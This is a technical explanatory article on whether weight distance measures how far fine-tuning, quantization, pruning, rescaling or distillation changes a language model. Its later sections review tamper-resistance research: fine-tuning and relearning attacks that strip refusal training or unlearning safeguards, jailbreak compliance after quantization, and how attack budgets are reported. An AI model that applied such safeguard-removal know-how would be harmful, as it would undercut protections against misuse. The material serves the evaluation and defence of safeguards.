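|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

L2 distance depends less on the number format than L0 does. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the first row of the random-walk table implies an L2 distance of about 1.7 in the float32 copy and about 0.5 in the stored file. Both are tiny next to a weight norm of about 1,660, so the weights moved only a little by either figure. By an L0 count, nearly all the weights would have changed in the float32 copy and almost none in the stored file.

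### Is rounding the whole explanation?

Two experiments support the rounding explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32 and got models with identical performance and no update sparsity. Zhu and colleagues kept bfloat16 but raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding only makes visible a pattern already present in the updates. The float32 copy adds up small updates, so a weight that training kept pushing in one direction would eventually reach a new stored value. In 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 could cross about 65 gaps between stored values. The weights that stay the same must therefore receive updates that are unusually small or mostly cancel out.

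They believe that the structure of the original model determines which weights these are. To test this, they compared five RL models that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they took the weights in one block of layers that had changed in at least one run and calculated what share had changed in both. This overlap was 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% for changes scattered at random. They also rotated some layers of a model, which changes the individual weights but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The overlap between a run on this model and a run on the unrotated model fell to chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high elsewhere.

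Rounding could also produce some of this pattern. Small weights change more easily in every run that starts from the same model, and a rotation alters which weights are small. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were overrepresented among those that RL changed. Repeating the rotation experiment with float32 weights, and comparing how far each weight moved, would help separate the two explanations.

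Mukherjee and colleagues favour a different explanation: RL mostly trains a model on text that the model already considers likely, so the model needs little correction. Their best evidence is that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO left less than 8% unchanged when the answers came from elsewhere and the model had no earlier training on similar data. In these cases, the source of the training text predicted how many weights stayed unchanged better than whether the method was RL or supervised fine-tuning. But the researchers relied partly on models published by other developers, so the learning rates may have differed as well.

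Adam also complicates this explanation, because a weight with small gradients still gets full-size updates if those gradients keep pointing the same way. Familiar text would therefore keep the weights in place only if it made the gradients less consistent, not just smaller. Otherwise, the low learning rate must explain why the weights move so little. Miahi and Belilovsky consider the learning rate the main factor, and say that RL uses low rates because training is unstable at higher ones.

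Many RL algorithms also include a penalty for moving the model's outputs away from those of the original model. Developers usually measure this difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty seems to have little effect on how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Zhu and colleagues reply that these algorithms restrain the model even without an explicit penalty, because they also limit how much one update can change the probability of each token. They prove that if a small step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, its size is limited to approximately

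$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2K/\mu} .$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the outputs respond when the weights move in the step's least influential direction. The bound is weak if the step includes directions that hardly affect the outputs, since $\mu$ is then close to zero. The bound also applies to one step at a time, so small steps could still add up to a large distance.

The evidence on longer runs is mixed. In a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall and then apparently level off at about 80%. Zhu and colleagues found that only 36% to 38% of weights were unchanged in two models from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps, compared with 46% to 54% in three other RL models with the same starting point. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of weights were unchanged despite a high step count, but its developers started from a different and far larger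 model.

### Small movements and large changes in ability

Some RL models gained a lot of ability while most of their stored weights stayed the same. Wu and colleagues report both sparsity, at the tolerance of 0.00001, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged | MATH accuracy before | MATH accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLinf-math-1.5B | RL | 70.9% | 33.9% | 67.5% |
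| MiniMath | Supervised | 60.4% | 33.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | RL | 85.7% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | RL | 76.7% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | RL | 46.5% | 71.5% | 77.6% |
| Aryabhata-1.0 | Supervised | 3.2% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Satori-SFT-7B | Supervised | 21.8% | 71.5% | 45.5% |

RLinf-math-1.5B doubled its accuracy with about 29% of its weights changed, while Aryabhata-1.0 had almost all of its weights changed and did not improve on this test. The developers used different data and had different goals, so the table doesn't show which kind of training is better. But it shows that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to the change in ability.

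Shenfeld and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of RL and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods and dozens of settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The float32 models performed just as well without any sparsity, so small weight changes may not be what protects old skills.

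The researchers then tested which measurements predict the loss of old skills. They took a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute weight changes, explained 34% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Two other measures of weight change explained 58% each. The researchers did not include the ordinary L2 distance in the comparison. The KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task explained 96%. In the language model experiments, the KL divergence explained 71%.

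Merging experiments also show small movements having large effects. Developers can merge two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. Wu and colleagues did this with two RL-trained models, Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero, and the merged model scored 63.0% on MATH. The two models had averaged 76.3%, and the model from which both started had scored 71.5%. The drop may be surprising, since the sparse changes made by RL should rarely collide.

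The weight changes in these two models were almost orthogonal (their cosine was close to zero). If the changes have lengths $a$ and $b$, the merged model is then $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}/2$ from the original, which is about 0.71 times $a$ when the lengths are equal. So the merged model was closer to the original than at least one of its parents was, but it performed worse than the original and both parents.

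Wu and colleagues think that separate RL runs find different, fragile shortcuts, which averaging destroys. Near-orthogonality by itself is weak evidence for this, since random movements in billions of dimensions are also almost orthogonal, and the paper's layer-by-layer comparison covers only RL models. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also smaller than the scores suggest. Averaging Aryabhata-1.0 and Satori-SFT-7B gave 71.9%, 13.4 points above the mean of their separate scores, but the gap was that large only because Satori-SFT-7B had scored so badly, and the merged model was barely better than the original. Still, averaging did no damage in that case, while the RL models lost much of their accuracy. A merging method that Wu and colleagues designed for RL models raised the RL result to 70.8%, still slightly below the original.

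### Training with a cap on distance

In RL, the weights stay close to their original values as a side effect. Other methods keep them close on purpose. L2-SP, which researchers developed for adapting image classifiers to new tasks, adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the starting point (the "SP" in the name):

$$\text{loss}(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert_2^2 .$$

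The further the weights move, the harder the penalty pulls them back. Suppose the loss has a constant gradient of size 1 that pushes the first weight of the four-weight model upward. With $\alpha = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight by 0.1 in the first step, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third. The total distance approaches 0.2, where the pull of the penalty equals that of the loss, and the weight never moves further than that, however many steps the training takes.

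L2-SP doesn't set a fixed limit, since twice the gradient would move the weight twice as far. There is a general bound, though. If the loss can't be negative and training ends with a penalised loss no higher than at the start, the distance is at most

$$\lVert w - w_0 \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{loss}(w_0)}{\alpha}} .$$

With a starting loss of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the bound on the distance is 2. The bound contains neither the number of steps nor the learning rate.

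Projection methods limit the weight distance directly. After each update, they check whether the weights are further than a radius $\gamma$ from the original weights. If so, they shrink the total change from the original until its length is exactly $\gamma$. With a radius of 0.2 and updates that each raise the first weight by 0.1, that weight goes from 4 to 4.2 in two steps. Every later step takes it to 4.3, and the projection returns it to 4.2. After 1,000 steps, the updates before projection add up to a length of 100, but the weight distance is still 0.2.

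Fast Trainable Projection, a more elaborate version, learns a separate limit for each layer during training. Layers that need to change more can then do so, but the developer no longer knows the final distance in advance. A guarantee that holds for any number of steps requires a maximum that training can't raise.

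## When do the weights move far with little or no training?

Compressing a model to run on a laptop can, without any training, move its weights about as far as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would. In some networks, the weights can move any distance without changing any output. Setting just one weight to zero can wreck a language model. The fine-tuning budget is close to zero in all these cases, so it doesn't measure how far the weights moved or how much the model's behaviour changed.

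### Rounding to 4 bits

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the 16 values are evenly spaced from $-2.6\sigma$ to $2.6\sigma$. Neighbouring values are then $5.2\sigma/15$, or about $0.35\sigma$, apart. Errors that spread evenly across a gap have a root mean square of the gap divided by $\sqrt{12}$:

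$$\frac{0.35\sigma}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.10\sigma$$

The weights themselves have a root mean square of $\sigma$, so the relative weight distance is about 10%. Just under 1% of the weights lie beyond the outermost values, which raises the figure to nearly 11%. This matches the random-walk estimate for 10,000 Adam steps on the model with 6.9 billion weights. If rounding takes ten operations per weight, it uses about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/2,400 of the compute for a single training step with 4,000 tokens.

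Measured errors are close to this. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) examined 4-bit copies of small chat models. The default format in that study spaces its 16 values between the smallest and largest weight in each group of 64. With this format, the median error per weight matrix was 9.3% to 9.4% of the matrix's norm. Two other 4-bit formats had errors of 11% to 12%.

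Models often lose little ability when quantized. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested how well models find information in patient records. At 4 bits, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1%, and that of Qwen3-30B from 95.1% to 94.1%. But at 8 bits, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B was only 65.1%. Rounding to 256 evenly spaced values instead of 16 should make the rounding error about 17 times smaller, so weight distance can't explain this result. The paper attributes such differences to the design of the model and the quantization scheme.

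The small groups are important because when a whole matrix shares the same 16 values, its largest weights determine the spacing for all the others. If the values run from $-20\sigma$ to $20\sigma$, the gaps are about $2.7\sigma$ wide, four out of five normally distributed weights round to zero, and the error is about 74% of the matrix's norm. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) found that 4-bit rounding with one scale per matrix caused substantial failures with every method it tested. Here, a larger distance does go with more damage. Changing how the values are spaced can also help. Elhoushi and Johnson (2025), in *any4*, got better accuracy by learning the 16 values than by using any of three standard sets.

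Kaya also tested whether the size of the rounding error determines its effect on refusals. Kaya compared the real 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B with copies whose weights had been moved by a controlled amount. Some of these had the rounding error with its sign reversed or its entries shuffled, and others had random noise of the same norm, as in some unlearning studies. Each copy then answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusal training. The original model complied with 45.0% of them, according to an AI judge.

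| Change to the weights | Size, relative to the rounding error | Change in compliance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | 1 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | 1 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled rounding error, three copies | 1 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three copies | 1 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the rounding error | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | 2 | −17.8 |

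Copies at the same distance from the original ranged from 10.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more compliant. Each estimate is uncertain by about 4 points, so the smaller changes could be chance, but chance can't explain the whole range. When Kaya kept the direction fixed and varied only the size of the error, compliance changed almost in proportion to it. So distance can be a good measure of how strong a change is if the changes being compared all point in the same direction.

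The direction of the effect also depended on the model. After rounding, Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2% of harmful replies that had been started for it, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test. Llama-3.2-3B complied less often after rounding, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so the lower compliance doesn't mean that it became better at recognising harm.

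### Different weights, identical outputs

For some changes, weight distance and behaviour have no connection at all. A simple two-layer network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, applies a function called ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $U$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers as they are. For any positive $\alpha$, it therefore satisfies $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying the first matrix by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ gives

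$$\frac{U}{\alpha}\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha W x) = \frac{U}{\alpha}\,\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(Wx) = U\,\text{ReLU}(Wx),$$

so the output is the same for every input. The weight distance, however, is

$$\sqrt{(\alpha-1)^2\lVert W\rVert^2 + (1-1/\alpha)^2\lVert U\rVert^2},$$

which grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, as long as $W$ isn't zero.

For example, a network with one hidden unit, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 turns an input of 1 into 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying the incoming weight by $\alpha = 10$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $\alpha$ changes them to 30 and 0.2, and the output is still 6. The weights have moved by 27.1, about 7.5 times their original norm.

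In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this rescaling to criticise the popular theory that networks do well on new data if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. They proved that rescaling can make the loss look as sensitive as one likes without changing what the network does. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that in larger networks, every hidden unit can have its own $\alpha$.

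Reordering hidden units also leaves the outputs unchanged, whether or not the network uses ReLU. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$, is a network with two hidden units, incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Swapping the units turns both lists into (−1, 1). All four weights have moved by 2, so the L2 distance is 4, or 200% of the original norm. Reordering never changes the norm, so the relative distance can't exceed 200%. Thoroughly shuffling a large layer whose units have unrelated weights gives a relative distance of about $\sqrt 2$, or 141%. That is more than the distances inferred earlier for specialist models trained on large amounts of data.

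Most large language models don't use plain ReLU, but they allow other exact rescalings. Many have layers that multiply two sets of hidden values together, where one set is a weight matrix times the input. Scaling that matrix up and the next one down by the same factor doesn't change the output. AWQ, a common quantization method, rescales the inputs to a layer before rounding and builds the correction into neighbouring layers. Its weights therefore aren't directly comparable with the originals, so Kaya didn't report a relative error for AWQ.

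A network and its rescaled copy have identical outputs, but they can still turn out differently after fine-tuning with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling shrinks the gradient for the first layer by a factor of $\alpha$ and increases the gradient for the second by the same factor. With plain gradient descent and $\alpha = 10$, a step therefore changes the first layer 100 times less than before rescaling, relative to the size of its weights, and the second layer 100 times more.

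### Adding distance on purpose

Most unlearning methods move the weights only slightly, and this creates a privacy problem. The difference between the original and the unlearned model resembles the gradient of the removed examples. Someone who has both models may be able to tell which examples the developer removed, or partly reconstruct them.

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, propose a defence that hides this signal by moving the weights further. At intervals during unlearning, WARP changes the weights to reduce

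$$\sum_{\text{forgotten examples}} \lVert \text{gradient} \rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2,$$

while keeping the loss on the retained data almost constant. The minus sign means that the procedure rewards distance from the original weights $w_0$.

Some of the experiments use exact rescaling, but most use weight changes that preserve the outputs only approximately, and only on the retained data. For example, if the third input to a layer is always zero on that data, WARP can freely change the weights attached to that input, though this may change the outputs on other data.

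Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods for image classifiers. They measured attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a forgotten example higher than an example the model never saw. Guessing gives 0.5. For attackers who could see only the model's outputs, the largest improvement was from 0.545 to 0.516, which removes 64% of the advantage over guessing. For attackers who had the weights, the best case was a fall from 0.659 to 0.533. The paper reports this as a 92% improvement, but these AUC values imply 79%. Accuracy on test images hardly changed, falling by at most about one percentage point. In a separate test with exact rescaling, the average squared error of reconstructed images rose from 0.10 to 0.21.

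WARP makes it harder to use weight distance as evidence of thorough unlearning. A developer could increase the distance by rescaling the weights of a model that had forgotten nothing, and anyone who checked only the distance would see a large change.

### Which symmetries can a better distance remove?

Dividing by the norm of the original weights doesn't solve the problem, as the 7.5-fold change above shows. Comparing the direction of each layer's weights by cosine similarity works if the whole layer has the same $\alpha$, but not if its hidden units have different values of $\alpha$.

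A more general solution is to put both models into a standard form before subtracting. For each hidden unit, let $A$ be the squared norm of its incoming weights and $B$ that of its outgoing weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) uses the inequality

$$s^2A + \frac{B}{s^2} \ge 2\sqrt{AB},$$

where $s$ is the rescaling factor. The two sides are equal only when $s^4 = B/A$, so exactly one rescaling has the smallest norm, and it makes the incoming and outgoing weights equally large. In the single-unit example, the weights (3, 2) and (30, 0.2) both become $(\sqrt 6, \sqrt 6)$, and their distance is zero, as it should be.

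Taking the smallest distance between any rescaled versions of the two models can make different models look the same. Weights of (3, 2) and (3, 5) give different outputs, but if both units are rescaled by 1,000, the weights become (3000, 0.002) and (3000, 0.005), which are only 0.003 apart. A large enough factor would bring them as close together as one likes.

Reordering requires another correction, matching similar hidden units in the two models before subtracting their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so this matters mainly when someone has deliberately reordered them or trained the two models separately.

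All these corrections cover only known symmetries. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that a measure can ignore rescaling and still react to other changes that preserve a network's outputs. For example, if all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. The rotations that Zhu and colleagues applied to a language model are another example. A standard form would not remove WARP's approximate moves either, because these change the model's outputs on some inputs.

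### Merging and pruning

Averaging two models' weights takes about two operations per weight, so the fine-tuning budget is almost zero even though the merged model inherits the effects of two training runs. Weight distance doesn't show whether the merge worked either, as we saw with the failed merge of two RL models in the previous section.

Merging two networks can fail completely if their hidden units are in different orders. For example, averaging the two versions of the network that computes $x$ makes all four weights zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

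Pruning sets some weights to zero, which moves the model by the norm of the removed weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, removing the smallest 30% moves the model by about 12% of its norm, and removing the smallest half moves it by about 27%. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which pretrained language models tolerated losing 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining.

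For a given number of removed weights, removing the smallest ones keeps the L2 distance as low as possible. But *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that this method consistently gave the worst perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (A model that always chose among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10.) With two other methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, most models stayed close to their original perplexity. Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, so it keeps some small weights with large inputs and removes larger weights instead. This moves the model further but usually does less damage. One exception was Falcon 7B, whose perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68 with Wanda.

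Developers typically fine-tune a pruned model to restore lost abilities, according to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026). Reporting only the budget for that fine-tuning would leave out the pruning, which moved the weights furthest.

### Small edits with large effects

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that removing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weights the paper had identified and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

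| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The largest weight in OLMo-1B has a magnitude of 0.83, so setting two weights to zero moves the model a distance of at most 1.17. If the typical weight size is 0.02, as assumed before, that is about 0.16% of the model's norm. Rounding to 4 bits moves a model more than 50 times as far.

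Subramanian and colleagues also set the two largest weights to zero in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. In one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest weight is 1.20 in size, so the harmless edit moved the weights further than the destructive edit to OLMo-1B did.

A weight can matter this much because its effect depends on what it multiplies. The destructive weights produce extremely large values inside the network. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 text samples that the researchers tried. *LoRaQ* (2026) gives a bound for a single layer that makes this clear. If $X$ holds the layer's inputs and only the weights change, from $W$ to $W'$, the bound becomes

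$$\lVert XW - XW' \rVert \le \lVert X \rVert \, \lVert W - W' \rVert .$$

A small weight distance therefore guarantees a small change in the layer's output only if the inputs aren't too large.

Training can cause similar damage without moving the weights far. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top 100 super weights of OLMo-1B for three epochs, and the model's accuracy fell from about 61% to 25%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. Both runs took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. If each step changed each weight by no more than the learning rate, the harmful run could have moved the weights a distance of at most about 0.4, and the helpful run at most about 2.7.

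Training can also repair a model without restoring its original weights. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to a single row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance but didn't recreate the deleted weight.

Other small edits are designed to change one thing precisely. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits a single fact, such as the city in which a language model places the Eiffel Tower. It treats one weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table that turns a vector $k$ for the subject into a vector $Wk$ for what the model recalls about it. To make the matrix return a new vector $v$ instead, the simplest edit is

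$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2} .$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same result as before. The edit has rank one, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. Its L2 norm is $\lVert v - Wk \rVert / \lVert k \rVert$, which can be very small when $k$ is large. Its L0 count could still be in the millions, since a rank-one change can alter every weight in the matrix. ROME uses a refined version of this edit that reduces the effect on other facts. It runs a short optimisation to find $v$ but doesn't train the weights.

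People who have a model's weights can also undo its refusal training with direct edits, without any gradient training, as Kaya notes.

### Distillation into a new architecture

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the student has a different number of layers or weights, the weight distance between the two is undefined, because their weights don't correspond to each other and so can't be subtracted.

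Distillation can take substantial compute. Suppose a student with 1 billion weights learns from Qwen3-8B on 10 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule. Running the teacher takes another 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at 2 operations per weight per token. The total is about 3,000 times the compute of the 375-step fine-tuning run in the first section.

If the student has the same architecture as the teacher but starts from random weights, the distance between their weights can be calculated but means very little. Two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms are about 141% apart, and a student that copied the teacher perfectly could still be that far away. The KL divergence between the models' outputs doesn't have this problem, and it requires only that both models assign probabilities to the same set of tokens. It was also the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments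 by Shenfeld and colleagues.

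## How do tamper-resistance tests state the attack a model survived?

People who test safeguards mostly measure attacks by fine-tuning budget, and none of the tests in this section limits how far the attacker may move the weights.

Researchers who attack image classifiers limit the attack by distance. They alter a photograph so that the classifier mislabels it, and a common rule lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a limit on the L∞ norm. A change that small is almost invisible, so a person would still give the photograph its old label, and any new label from the classifier is a mistake. There is no similar reason to limit changes to weights, because nobody looks at them. Someone who has downloaded a model can move its weights any distance as long as the model still works afterwards, but may be limited by a lack of money, suitable data or skill.

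A budget can also describe attacks that don't change the weights. In one of their attacks, Hossain and colleagues optimised a few vectors that enter the model along with the user's request. The weight distance is zero, but a run took seven to eight times as much computation as one of their fine-tuning attacks.

### Ten thousand steps against filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports resistance to one of the largest attack budgets in the field. Most developers add safeguards by teaching a finished model to refuse requests or suppress what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document with at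 least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of this biology but did not eliminate it. The filtered models answered 34% to 35% of 868 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The original test had 405 more questions, which the researchers dropped because three other language models could answer them from the answer options alone.

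The attack was meant to teach the models the missing material. Each run made two passes through 24,453 documents on the subject, for a total of 305 million tokens, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each step covered 16 texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so a run would take at least 9,300 steps, and the reported 10,000 is probably rounded. By the $6ND$ rule, a run that trains all the weights uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the compute used for the original training.

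The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They report the average result, although a real attacker would keep the most successful run.

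They also repeated the attack with the same settings on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous biology, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A step count is therefore little use for describing an attack without a description of the data. It can also be little use for judging a safeguard, since some safeguards fail even when nobody is trying to remove them.

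The paper reports several attacks that the filtered models did not withstand:

- An attack on the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, with only 64 optimisation steps. It failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught them tricks for multiple-choice tests.
- The filtered models could use dangerous information if a passage containing it was part of the question. Adding circuit breaking helped here.
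- No model resisted fine-tuning combined with such a passage, whichever safeguards it had.

Filtering may also work only against harms that depend on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but it can be rude or compliant without having read any particular document.

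They don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and the skill to run many more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. One attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which comes to about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

Data may be the larger obstacle. The collection of documents, along with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar. If so, the number of steps measures the cheapest part of the attack. But they also note that nobody knows how much effort must go into a dataset before fine-tuning on it becomes dangerous, and an attacker who obtains someone else's collection avoids most of the cost.

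### Steps, examples and passes through the data

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers by number of steps, number of different examples, and steps multiplied by batch size. Theirs was the largest by all three measures.

Ranking attacks by steps alone can be misleading because batch sizes differ. An attack of 3,000 steps with one example per step processes 3,000 examples, while an attack of 500 steps with 128 examples per step processes 64,000, about 21 times as many. Multiplying steps by batch size can also overstate an attack, because papers often list the largest number of steps and the largest batch size tested. If these come from different runs, no single run processed that many examples.

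The number of examples processed also differs from the number of distinct examples. Hossain and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack setting is 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step, but the dataset has only 1,350 examples, so the model would process each one about 12 times.

Researchers don't always distinguish training steps from training examples. O'Brien and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier safeguards struggle to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. In the introduction they put the limit at several hundred steps or fewer, and later at dozens or hundreds of examples. At 16 examples per step, 100 examples take only about six steps.

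### Learning rate and optimizer

An attack can have thousands of steps and still be weak if its learning rate is too low. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a way to predict which unlearned models will resist relearning, but it also measures how much the attack settings matter. The researchers used a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights that had learned facts about invented people. Several unlearning methods then removed a tenth of the facts, and a relearning attack fine-tuned each resulting model for one epoch on both the forgotten and the retained facts.

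Chen and colleagues scored the result by extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that must be given the first 40% of an answer before it can complete the rest word for word scores 0.6. The table gives this score for three unlearning methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations, NPO trains the model away from the forgotten answers, and FRP, their own method, sets selected weights to zero. The reference model was not trained on the forgotten facts.

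| Learning rate (AdamW, one epoch) | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU appears to be the most robust of the three methods. Doubling the rate while keeping the number of steps, examples and FLOP the same makes it the least robust by a wide margin. The highest rate damages the models. The RMU model's general usefulness score falls from 0.581 to 0.445, and the model can no longer reproduce much of anything.

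Chen and colleagues therefore disregard any setting in which the attack recovers little whichever method was used, because that result could mean either a strong safeguard or a weak attack. FRP had the lowest extraction strength of the three methods in all eight remaining settings. But its usefulness score was only 0.405 before the attack, so some of this resistance had come with a loss of usefulness.

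They then kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁴ and changed the optimizer. The results for the RMU model were:

| Optimizer (learning rate 10⁻⁴, one epoch) | Extraction strength | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.035 | 0.574 |
| AdamW | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| Adafactor | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| Adagrad | 0.597 | 0.590 |

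One epoch with SGD recovered nothing, while one epoch with Adagrad recovered more than half of a typical answer and left the model as useful as before. The ceilings from the second section can explain most of this difference, because SGD had hardly moved the model. At this learning rate, an SGD step moves the whole model by 0.0001 if the gradient has a norm of 1, while an Adam step can move a model with a billion weights by about 3.

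Adagrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of the squares of that weight's gradients so far, so its updates shrink as training goes on. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the update equals the learning rate at the first step and a tenth of it at the hundredth. Over 100 steps, Adagrad at 10⁻⁴ moves such a weight by about 0.0019, and AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁵ moves it by 0.002. The two attacks also had nearly the same extraction strengths, 0.597 and 0.611. So Adagrad may have worked simply because it reduced an excessive learning rate to a suitable one.

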